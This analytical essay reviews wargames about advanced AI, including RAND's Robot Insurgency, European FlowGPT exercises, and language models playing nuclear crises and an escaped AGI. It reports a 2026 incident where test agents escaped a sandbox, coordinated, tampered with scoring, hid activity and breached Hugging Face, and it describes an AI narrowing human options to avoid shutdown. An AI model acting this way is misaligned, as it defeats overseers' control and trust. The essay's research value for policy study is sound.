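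The committee also doesn't need to be certain that China is responsible before it acts. Suppose it believes that mobilising against an innocent China would do three times as much harm as asking a guilty China for help. If those are its only choices, it should mobilise only when it thinks China is more than 75% likely to be responsible. If it believes instead that asking a guilty China for help would do three times as much harm, the threshold is 25%. The committee can at least debate the relative harms in advance, without intelligence about a particular attack.

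Knowing that an AI agent carried out an attack doesn't settle who was responsible. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies, and said the hackers very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. To establish responsibility, Robot Insurgency's players wanted a way to trace agents to their origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The second briefing gives them the answer by stating that the agents are uncontrolled. In a real crisis, a government that had launched the agents on purpose could claim to have lost control of them, and its rivals might struggle to disprove this.

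China really was the attacker in RAND's Societal Warfare games, and those players also struggled to decide in time. So a committee can't solve the problem by always assuming that the attacker is an AI, or always assuming that it is China.

### Steps worth taking whoever was responsible

The players also looked for what they called no-regret responses, which would make sense no matter who had attacked. They wanted to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military assets such as command and communications systems. They also wanted to isolate data centres the attackers might have compromised, and draw up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

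Some of these measures are not entirely "no-regret". Disconnecting a data centre could interrupt a hospital or bank that depends on it. The players worried about the side effects of emergency measures and asked for estimates of the social and economic damage, but nobody had prepared any. Much of the work of strengthening defences takes longer than a week and has to begin before the attack.

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected, but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or how to disconnect them safely. Having no better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list is too broad for deciding what to disconnect first, because a sector such as energy contains far too many installations.

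The companies that make and operate the robots would have to help shut them down, and many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers. Some players proposed building physical off switches into the robots, in case the attackers had already compromised the software. Two groups discussed the implications for security and civil rights. A government that can switch off every delivery robot in a city has considerable power over the people who rely on them, and if the switch works remotely, an attacker might be able to use it too.

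### After the agents had spread

By the second turn, the players were much less confident that anything would work. Smith and colleagues report that many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be "nearly impossible" because it had already spread so far. All four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Such weapons would also destroy uninfected equipment and have little effect on copies of the agents in other countries.

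Some of the players' wishes conflicted. In every run, at least some players argued that only AI could defend networks against attacks by AI, and wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the crisis. But that research would need data centres, which the players also wanted to isolate. Every group's plan required coordination with companies and foreign governments, but one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems it needed for this, so it wanted a secure means of communication ready beforehand. All the groups wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI.

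Two groups argued about what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defence. Others feared that crowds would wreck equipment the government needed to end the crisis. The groups agreed only that the government would need clear public messages, whatever it decided.

The agents' silence also made them hard to deter or bargain with, because deterrence depends on threatening something the opponent values, and nobody could say what these agents valued. Players asked for a psychological analysis of the AI, as they might for a foreign leader, and for rules of engagement covering an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

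The pessimism in the second turn is weak evidence about real AI, because RAND had scripted the agents' worldwide spread whatever the players did. The game therefore can't show whether isolating every suspect data centre in the first turn would have contained them.

Smith and colleagues planned further runs that would fill part of this gap. In some, players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or the country might already have invested in protecting its infrastructure. In others, the players would criticise a response plan written in advance. If committees that knew the attacker's identity still disagreed about what to do, faster attribution would be less valuable than the first four groups believed.

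### Losing control without an attack

*Robot Insurgency* begins with an unmistakable event, but Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote it, has since described a loss of control that people might not notice. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he explains how he and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled the gradual erosion of human decision-making. People may automate themselves out of some decisions and give AI systems what amounts to a vote in others. In the subtlest case, which he calls agenda control, people still choose, but an AI has decided which options they see.

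RAND's committees would be vulnerable to agenda control, because the players discuss courses of action that their staffs have supposedly prepared. If the staffs had used an AI to prepare them, the AI could leave out the option of shutting it down, and the committee might never notice. A designer could test this by removing one obvious option from the briefing and seeing whether anyone asked for it. Boudreaux suggests that real organisations should monitor how often people overrule an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision they have handed over to AI.

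In October 2026 RAND published a review of loss of control based on 26 games it ran between June 2025 and February 2026. The review's five scenarios are Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, and Remote Control. Robot Insurgency is not among them. The choice of scenarios suggests RAND now looks for loss of control in economic and energy crises as well as in sudden attacks by machines.

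The review covers a wider range of crises than the four Robot Insurgency runs, but 26 games is not a large sample for five scenarios, an average of about five runs each. The scenarios also differ in how much they can reveal about escaped AI. RAND used Business and Civil Society in a separate review of economic disruption too, which also covers 26 games, and some sessions may count in both. Players who spend two hours on mass unemployment may offer useful views on who controls AI companies, but they are not testing how to stop a runaway agent.

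### The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Between 45 and 60 senior policymakers took part in the three sessions of the European exercises that RAND published in July 2026, compared with 17 current and former officials in all four runs of Robot Insurgency. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute.

Shamir and colleagues gave the officials a crisis that people had caused. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded and publicly backed the company that made it. In the second turn, an equally capable competitor appeared with few safety restrictions and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. A government can press FlowGPT's developer to keep criminals out, but it has no similar leverage over people running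 their own copies of the competitor.

In both games, the players end up facing an AI that nobody can switch off from a single place. The Europeans at least had human opponents, whom the police could try to arrest. Those opponents wanted money or power, which was easier to understand than the silence of the agents in Robot Insurgency.

The Europeans asked for much of what the Americans had wanted. They had no baseline assessment of which infrastructure was most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. They found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. They also had to rely on the developer for information about its own model, which they could not check independently. These similarities make it less likely that the American players' requests simply reflected Washington's habits, though all the sessions used RAND's method.

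The largest difference was in recognising the crisis. The Europeans had no agreed point at which cyberattacks became a national emergency, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. In Robot Insurgency, 26 people had died before the meeting began, so it was already clear that this was an emergency. The officials wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. For a takeoff, the threshold would have to be some sign of rapidly improving AI, because a government that waited for deaths might act too late.

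The officials also had political reasons to hesitate, because acting against FlowGPT meant harming an industry their government considered strategic and admitting that it had backed the wrong company. A takeoff could well begin at a company its government was proud of, and ministers might want very strong evidence before closing it.

The Europeans found it more useful to give specific advice to the most exposed organisations than to issue broad public warnings or say nothing. This would not have settled the American players' argument about civilians and robots, but it might have given them somewhere to start.

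### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

A real attack in July 2026 raised a question similar to the one in Robot Insurgency's first turn. Between 11 and 13 July, intruders compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July and found the next day that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

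OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* describes how the agents exploited a weakness in another company's software to get online, then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information they could use in the test. In its technical report that August, OpenAI called their actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

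Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated what the agents had done. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. OpenAI expected the agents to work separately, but they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared discoveries. Some tried to interfere with the scoring, and others explored ways to alter or hide their activity. In its August report, METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

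This incident was not a takeoff, because the agents got past their restrictions with abilities they already had, and the published accounts do not describe them as making themselves more intelligent. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a "significant loss of control", because the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the attack, had judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control.

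Part of this disagreement is about how bad an event must be to count as a loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls an event a "deviation" if it causes limited harm, a "bounded" loss of control if it causes great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and a "strict" loss of control if the damage is extremely severe and permanent. The July attack looks like a deviation. The second turn of Robot Insurgency would be at least a bounded loss of control, and the players who saw no effective response feared something close to a strict one.

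The attack still helps us judge how realistic the game's attribution problem is. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the intrusion began, so the week between RAND's two turns is about right. Hugging Face said an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from start to finish, but that description would fit either a foreign government's weapon or a test that had gone wrong. A committee meeting on 17 July to decide on a response would not yet have known that the agents were OpenAI's.

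OpenAI traced the agents from activity in its own systems. This suggests that a committee may get an answer fastest by asking every major AI developer to search its records at once. The attack led other companies to search theirs, and both Anthropic and Meta found breaches they had not known about. Developers can find breaches much faster if they are already monitoring their systems. In another July test, the UK's AI Security Institute stopped its agents and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*.

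Searching records only works if a developer has kept them and is willing to share what it finds. Agents that hid their activity or moved to other people's computers would leave less evidence, and a company might withhold its findings to protect itself. If the agents came from a Chinese laboratory, the US government would have to ask the Chinese government for information, and the private channel that the players wanted could also be used for this.

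If a takeoff were as fast as Vinge imagined, an investigation as slow as the one in July might not identify the AI's owner until the takeoff was over.

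## Language models as players and as the machine

RAND scripted the rogue agents' moves in Robot Insurgency, and in the AI Futures exercise a person invents the AI's moves. A language model could choose these moves instead, as the Carlisle workshop suggested when it proposed adding existing AI to its game. Designers have also used language models for two easier tasks, playing a country and adjudicating. In most published experiments, the models play countries in a crisis, often a nuclear one, and their behaviour depends heavily on the game.

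### Models in place of people

The closest comparison between models and experts used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 107 national security experts into 21 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams had two moves and 21 possible actions. In the first move, they decided how the navy could use a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever they had decided, they learned in the second move that the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

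Each model then played the same game 80 times, writing the discussion of an imaginary six-person team and choosing the team's actions. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched them on eight. Some of these matches may be misleading, since 21 teams are too few to reveal small differences.

The imaginary discussions were poor, with players making short statements and rarely disagreeing. This "farcical harmony" persisted even when the researchers stressed that the players had to talk their way to an agreement. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. The president's instructions ranked protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation third, yet adding them to GPT-3.5's briefing made it fire on the Chinese boats in about 17 more games per 100.

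In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior officers (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and the five turns covered about a day. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage and began undersea operations that Russia could deny. The attachés split between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

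Experts on Russia found these moves plausible but too rational. The model never made a nuclear threat or acted disproportionately, though the experts thought the Kremlin sometimes would. Wolfe traces this partly to the prompt, which told the model to subtract points for the risk of escalation. The prompt also gave Vladimir Putin's government the most weight in decisions without describing Putin's temperament, so the model played Russia as a well-run bureaucracy.

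### Payne's nuclear crises

Models have behaved much less cautiously in other games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other or copies of themselves. Both sides moved simultaneously. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

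The models chose from a menu of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne reports tactical (battlefield) use of nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

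The 95% figure may include a few games in which neither side fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counts any game in which a side reached limited nuclear use or anything higher on the menu, and two of the higher actions are threats against cities. Even so, the models showed little reluctance to use nuclear weapons, and none chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario set a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against the other models. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, often by turning to nuclear threats or strikes as time ran out. Someone who watched only the games without deadlines would have thought it a very safe model.

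### Why the models escalated

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to back down or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if an enemy believes their threats. Officials express their doubts in private, so companies can't collect them as training data.

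In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an essay for War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026) suggest that escalation comes from the goal a game sets. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and could make any move they could describe. In the first version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but found a way out of the crisis. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

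Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A side that made a concession while its opponent attacked would lose ground, which may be why no model made one. Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, each leader learned that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and a human player in that position might well have fired too.

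But the rules can't explain everything, because the models evidently differed in how readily they escalated under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a scenario about alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went further than hinting at nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini were threatening each other's cities, or close to it, within 16 turns.

The training text can't be the only cause either. Lamparth and colleagues mention that when the American military replaced human players with computer models in early wargames, play became more "rational" and nuclear use more common. Those programs were not language models and had not been trained on books about deterrence. And if League and Dawson used the same model throughout, its training text was the same when it avoided war as when it went to war. The text may still determine how a model interprets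 an order to settle a dispute on its own terms.

A third possible cause, a menu of options that includes nuclear weapons, doesn't by itself lead models to use them often. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 76 nuclear crises, with five possible answers each time. Each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers, but recommended actual use in less than 2%.

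This is less reassuring than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues count single answers while Payne counts entire games. His two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it, so a study counting answers would report 2% and a study counting games would report 47% for models that behave identically.

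The menu may still matter because it leaves out compromises. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of their questions with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. They chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation. League and Dawson's players could make such offers at any time, which may have helped them avoid war.

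League and Dawson acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right. Their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the freedom of movement, and they ran each version only a few times. Models are also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked a model each of their crisis questions five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. If a game leads to nuclear use half the time, three runs in a row will still end without it one time in eight, and a researcher could easily credit that result to a change in the rules.

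To separate the causes, someone would have to run four versions of one game many times each: with a set goal and a menu, with only the goal, with only the menu, and with neither. They would also need several models, because running one model a thousand times measures its bias precisely but doesn't remove it, as League and Dawson point out. Finding out whether a model escalates more than people do would take human players, which neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had.

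### Models as adjudicators

Control teams need help with adjudication, and a language model can rule in seconds on a move that no rule covers. Panda and Reddie, who are sceptical about models as players, suggest that control teams use them to check whether an unusual move fits the scenario, prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask, and look for contradictions before the game begins.

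Army War College faculty already correct a model's proposed rulings in Pacific Strategy. The college says it also uses models to write scenarios, an approach inspired by "free Kriegsspiel" (U.S. Army War College, 2026). In this nineteenth-century form of wargame, an experienced umpire's judgement replaced most of the rule book. A model can imitate that umpire's fluency but has no experience of command.

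A model's rulings could also depend on irrelevant details. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the answer options each time they asked a question. On the arms-control questions, which had two options, Llama 4 Maverick picked whichever came second 65% of the time. An adjudicating model might similarly favour the team whose plan it read last. A control team can check for this by swapping the order of the plans and asking again. If the ruling changes, a person should decide.

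If one model plays the AI while a copy of it adjudicates, the copy may overlook flaws in the player's arguments because it has the same blind spots. Using a different company's model would help, though models trained on much the same text may still share some blind spots. Today's models would also have as much trouble as a human umpire judging a superhuman plan.

### GPT-4 as an escaped AGI

In at least one game, an actual AI has played the AGI. Griffin and Riggs (2024), in *Transcript of GPT-4 playing a rogue AGI in a Matrix Game*, describe an online session of QuAI Sera Sera, a matrix game. Matrix games have few rules and no list of permitted moves. A player proposes an action and argues that it will succeed, and the other players can argue that it won't. The umpire weighs the arguments, adjusts a dice roll to reflect them and announces what happened.

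For example, suppose an escaped AI tries to hide copies of itself on university computers. The umpire decides that the attempt succeeds if two dice add up to seven or more, a 58% chance. The AI's player argues that universities are slow to fix security holes, and the umpire adds one to the roll, which raises the chance to 72%. If another player points out that the government warned universities about the AI last turn, the umpire may remove the extra point.

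In the QuAI Sera Sera session, six people represented social, national and economic powers, and GPT-4 played ADA, an AGI that had recently escaped. A human operator passed messages between GPT-4 and the game, and the six people didn't know that GPT-4 was playing ADA. GPT-4 started private conversations with other players, replied when they started one, and supported its actions with arguments. Griffin and Riggs thought it played confidently and competently. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* lists a matrix game called "An AI playing an AGI", which may be the same game or a later one.

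The format suits an AGI better than chess or Go does, because ADA could try anything GPT-4 could put into words. It also tests persuasion more directly than the AI Futures exercise does, because GPT-4 had to write its arguments and a person decided whether to accept them.

However, a matrix game rewards arguments that convince the umpire, whether or not the plans would work, and language models are very good at sounding convincing. This was also only one game, and no human played ADA for comparison. The 2024 model's competent play shows that an AI can play the role, but a superhuman AI would presumably act in more alarming ways.

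### A present-day model in the machine's seat

A current model can give a takeoff game some of the speed that a human player can't. In the Arctic game, some of the attachés said ChatGPT's quick replies kept them under constant pressure to reassess the risks. With a model playing the AI, a control team would no longer need a chess clock to make that side faster, though it might have to slow the model down so that the humans could play.

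Models can surprise their opponents too. In one of Payne's games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. Gemini judged that it was bluffing and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. An officer reading the same record might also have expected a conventional attack.

But a model can surprise people without superhuman ability. A current model can't demonstrate strategies that only a far more capable system could find, and it doesn't improve itself between turns. Players who beat today's model learn little about their chances against its distant successors.

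The prompt is the other serious limit. If the staff tell a model that it is an escaped AGI and must survive at any cost, they have already decided much of what it will do, just as League and Dawson did when they gave Red its goal. The model may also imitate stories about escaped AIs. With a milder prompt, a model trained to be cautious might play a rogue AI with too much restraint. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 showed restraint because human raters rewarded cautious answers during its training. Staff would need to try several prompts and show the players afterwards which one they had used. They should also hide the date of the last turn from the model, since a known deadline might make it take risks for reasons unrelated to a takeoff.

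Panda and Reddie argue that games played entirely by models show how models behave but reveal little about how people would fight a war. League and Dawson agree, but they think machine decisions deserve study in their own right, because people will probably make more of their strategic choices with AI advice. In a takeoff game, people should still play the presidents and generals, because Panda and Reddie's objection applies to those roles. It applies less to the AI's role, where the designer wants to see how a machine behaves.

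A person in that seat wouldn't be superhuman either, and would usually think much like everyone else at the table. Using models also makes games faster to repeat. League and Dawson expect researchers to get hundreds of runs in hours when AI plays every side, compared with dozens over months with people. A college could play one takeoff game against each new generation of models and record how the AI won, how long the humans took to notice and which defences stopped working. It would need new human players each time, because officers who had already lost to an earlier model would know what to look for.

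## What the games share, where they differ and what they can prove

The main games about very advanced AI differ in how the AI advances, who plays it and what decides the results.

| Game and organiser | Players | Length | How AI advances | Who plays the AI | What decides the results | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlisle workshop, US Army War College | About two dozen officers and civilian experts, who were designing a game | Two days | One side has a fixed advantage | A team with extra time or information, or a real program | Umpire | None known |
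| Intelligence Rising, researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State | AI company staff, students, insurers, think-tank researchers | About four hours | Technology tree, research budgets and dice | Nobody; the facilitator narrates the ending | Facilitator and dice | 43 from 2020 to 2024 |
| AI Futures exercise, AI Futures Project | People from AI and national security, about a dozen in one session | Three to four hours, sometimes longer | At the pace of *AI 2027*, unless players stop it | A player, who rolls for the AI's goals | Facilitator and dice | About 25 before April 2025, more since |
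| Two Moonshots, RAND | 10 to 16 people chosen for their careers and knowledge | Two hours | A briefing announces it | Nobody | Fixed script | 6 |
| Cyber Surprise, RAND | Analysts, outside experts, some former senior officials | Two hours | A briefing reveals a finished system | Nobody | Fixed script | 6 |
| Robot Insurgency, RAND | 17 current or former officials, 33 analysts | Two hours | The agents spread but don't improve | Nobody; RAND scripted its moves | Fixed script | 4 |
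| QuAI Sera Sera, described by Griffin and Riggs | Six people | One online session | An AGI has already escaped | GPT-4 | Umpire, arguments and dice | 1 |

AI becomes more capable during play in only two of these games. In Intelligence Rising, it advances through a technology tree until someone deploys a finished system, and the facilitator then narrates what happens. In the AI Futures exercise, it keeps improving while the players try to deal with it. RAND's players learn about AI's progress from a briefing, and nothing they decide in the meeting changes its pace.

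A human player chooses the AI's moves in the AI Futures exercise, and GPT-4 chooses them in QuAI Sera Sera. The agents in Robot Insurgency obey no human but follow RAND's script, so they can't change their plans in response to a committee's clever move. In Intelligence Rising, the AI's goals matter only after the last turn.

The AI Futures exercise is therefore the only one in which the AI both becomes more capable and decides what to do. This also makes it depend heavily on its facilitator, who has to rule on what works each time the AI gains an ability or tries something new. RAND's games avoid those rulings because they follow a script and no one plays the AI.

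### Setting the AI's abilities

Every designer has to invent figures for what a superhuman AI can do, and the games differ in how easily players can tell that the figures are made up.

Intelligence Rising handles this best because its assumptions are in the rules, where players can argue with them. The game designer Volko Ruhnke, writing for the Australian defence website The Forge, sees this as the great advantage of board games over computer simulations, because no code is hidden and players who operate the designer's model can compare its simplifications with their own view of the world. Someone who doubts that better language models lead to AGI can point to the branch of the tree where they do. In the AI Futures exercise, the overall pace comes from a published story, but players learn what the facilitator thinks an AI can do only from the facilitator's rulings.

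The drawback is that Intelligence Rising can't surprise its designers about the technology. Visible assumptions can also be wrong. In the foreword to Bae's collection, Sterrett cites the statistician George Box, who wrote that all models are wrong and that the practical question is how wrong they can be before they stop being useful. Nobody can yet test the assumptions at the top of the technology tree the way a navy can test its model of a torpedo, by firing one.

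### Playing the AI

Designers have people play ministers because, as Ruhnke puts it, humans "tend to make good simulators of humans". People can play a president or a company boss fairly well, but that gives no reason to expect them to do well at playing a mind far beyond any human's.

The AI Futures exercise has the best way so far for a person to play a superhuman AI, because the player only has to hide the AI's goals and announce its moves. As a result, we can't learn from the game how persuasive such an AI would be.

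Robot Insurgency avoids the problem by using agents that never communicate. The committee faces something it can't understand, and no staff member has to play it. But the agents also can't lie, bargain or threaten, which might be an intelligent opponent's most useful moves. GPT-4, which is not human, could make such moves in QuAI Sera Sera, but it was not superhuman.

### Keeping time

An hour of play covers about three years in Intelligence Rising, two to six months in the AI Futures exercise, and about an hour in a RAND committee meeting. RAND's game therefore has the most realistic pace, but it skips the days between meetings, when most of a fast takeoff would happen.

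Compressed time usually seems to favour the humans, who can stop and think while a fast machine waits, but it can also work against them in a takeoff that lasts months. If AI Futures players argue for ten minutes about a message to Beijing, they use up a third of a turn, or between ten days and a month of simulated time. Real officials with that long to decide could consult engineers, lawyers and allies, and think it over. Some of the bad decisions in these games may come from the game's time limits rather than the speed of the takeoff.

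### What the players already believe

The result of a game like Two Moonshots depends partly on who plays. Its players had the same briefing but gave different advice because they disagreed about what AGI was and whether the first country to build it would stay ahead.

For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues first invited officials whose current or last office dealt significantly with AI policy. They then added people from national security agencies that AGI might affect, then people whom invitees recommended, and then policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. They wanted both technical experts and non-experts, and invited officials from the Treasury and the Commerce Department as well as from defence and intelligence. Most of these steps still favour people who already think AI is important, and invitees often recommend people with similar views. The president's real advisers might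 include several who had barely thought about AI.

The AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" session handled this best by making belief part of a role, whatever the player privately thought. This lets a game explore what would happen if a particular government became worried, but it can't show how likely that is. A player with assigned convictions may also stick to them more firmly than a minister who has to face voters.

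### Schelling's impossibility theorem

The best-known argument for learning from games comes from Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist. In *The Role of War Games and Exercises* (1987), a chapter that Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length, he granted that games make people work harder and let them try out policies they would not want to propose seriously, but he thought neither advantage gave a game any insight that ordinary analysis could not reach. The important difference, he argued, is that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

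A planner's list of possible enemy responses leaves out whatever he has failed to imagine. An opponent in a game has a different imagination and a reason to look for what the planner missed. The opponent may still overlook the most important omission, and what he does find might not be possible outside the game. A sceptical colleague who read the plan might also notice something missing, but he would have less reason to keep looking for ways to beat it.

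Schelling was especially interested in how each side reads the other's actions. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned something about Kennedy's intentions from the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 that he might not have learned from a letter. The sender of such a message can't judge alone how the other side will take it, so a game about these messages needs a player on the other side. RAND's committees have no such player. Governments can misread each other in Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise, which is a good reason to keep using these games even if their AI is crude.

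Schelling's argument is less useful for the AI's own moves. Twelve people can list more possibilities than one person can, but they may all miss a strategy that no human would think of.

Schelling helped run crisis games for President Kennedy's officials. According to Arms Control Wonk (2017), a series of three-day games took place at Camp David from September 1961 to October 1963, and the most senior participant was the attorney general, Robert Kennedy. As far as the blog's author knew, the Pentagon had never released the official reports. Without them, outsiders can't check what the players learned or whether anyone used it.

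### Parson's four uses for a game

In *What Can You Learn from a Game?* (1996), Edward Parson, who works mainly on environmental policy and negotiation, asked what kinds of knowledge a game can produce. A 2007 summary on the blog A Horse of Peas describes his verdicts on using games to run experiments, teach decision makers, find new ideas and combine different kinds of expertise.

Parson thought games were unsuitable for most experiments because the people running a complex game can't easily repeat it while controlling everything that might affect it. A short, simple negotiation exercise comes closer to an experiment than a large game about a new problem. By this standard, RAND's two-hour scripts are better suited to experiments than Intelligence Rising.

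He also doubted that a game could teach decision makers the essentials of a complex policy problem. The lesson built into the game would have to be true, important and fairly lasting. It would also have to matter more in practice than what officials understand better than the designers. Intelligence Rising teaches that racing ends badly unless people cooperate early. That lesson is plainly important if it is true, but the designers can't check it against any past race to AGI. A minister may also know more than they do about whether a rival government would keep an agreement. A Horse of Peas replies that a game can still help by making a leader pay attention to a neglected threat, provided the designers have assessed the threat accurately, but people dispute whether they have done so for a hard takeoff.

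Parson thought most of the value of existing games lay in the third use, finding new ideas. He set conditions for this use too: players must be free to challenge the game's design as equals of its designers, and a critical debrief must test whether the game's lessons apply outside it. Intelligence Rising partly meets these conditions, since players can dispute the facilitator's rulings afterwards. RAND's players review their own advice, which is useful but doesn't by itself test the scenario they were given.

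The last use, combining expertise, seemed promising to him, although few designers had made it their main purpose. It might suit games about a takeoff particularly well. An engineer may know how to isolate a data centre, a lawyer may know who can order it, and an economist may know what would stop working. Any plan to do this needs all three answers, and playing a game together gives the three experts a reason to notice where their answers conflict.

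### What four runs can show

Smith and colleagues cite Parson to support using games when nobody yet understands how the parts of a problem fit together. Four runs of a scenario are too few to judge which policies are best, and a short calculation shows why.

Suppose a team runs a game four times and it ends badly every time. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate of bad endings runs from about 40% to 100%, so a bad ending could be almost certain or somewhat less likely than a good one. The interval leaves out lower rates at which four bad endings in a row would have less than a 2.5% chance. At a rate of 40%, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 2.6%, which is just high enough to include.

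The same arithmetic applies to the players' choices in Robot Insurgency, but not to the agents' spread, which RAND wrote into every run. In all four runs, players worried that more attacks were coming. Smith and colleagues report that this uncertainty would have pushed the players towards more aggressive action and preventive steps, even disruptive ones. If all four committees did lean that way, the share of similar committees that would do the same could still be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

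This assumes the runs were independent, but the committees shared a scenario, an organiser and a recruitment process in which some guests suggested others. If the four runs contain only as much information as two independent ones, the lower end of the interval falls to 16%.

Repeating a game narrows the estimate of how often players would make a given choice, but slowly. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises, with 119 participants in total, about the accidental release of a virus that an AI had designed. If all ten groups had made the same choice, the 95% confidence interval for how often similar groups would make it would start at 69%. Raising the lower end above 90% takes 36 unanimous runs. Intelligence Rising has been played at least that many times, and no team delayed deployment over imminent safety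 concerns. If the facilitators offered that choice in 40 games, the interval for how often a team would accept runs from zero to about 9%. That range applies to similar players under the same rules, not to real companies.

Comparisons need even more data. Suppose a team tests a new response plan in four sessions and runs another four without it. Three of the sessions with the plan end well, and none of the sessions without it do. Even if the plan makes no difference, chance alone would put all three good endings in the same group one time in seven.

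### The critics and the reply

League and Dawson, who ran their own nuclear games with AI players, think wargamers often claim more than their methods allow. They write in War on the Rocks that most of the games they reviewed that were presented as analytic had not properly measured statistical significance, allowed for bias or run enough baselines for comparison. They accept that players are expensive and hard to control, since people differ in background and even from day to day. They also say games push players to act much more than real life does. In Cyber Surprise, a committee that had met to discuss courses of action may always have been more likely to recommend one than to wait.

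Teachers of negotiation have similar doubts about role play. The Consensus Building Approach (2012), a blog on the subject, notes that there have been few, if any, controlled experiments comparing role play with other teaching methods. It lists criticisms that students face none of the pressure of real life, and that after a debrief the same group can't play the game again as if it were new. Replaying is also a problem for Robot Insurgency, because anyone who has played it knows who is behind the attack.

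A scripted crisis also determines much of what players can conclude. The designers chose the crisis, so the weaknesses it exposes aren't necessarily the ones the government should worry about most.

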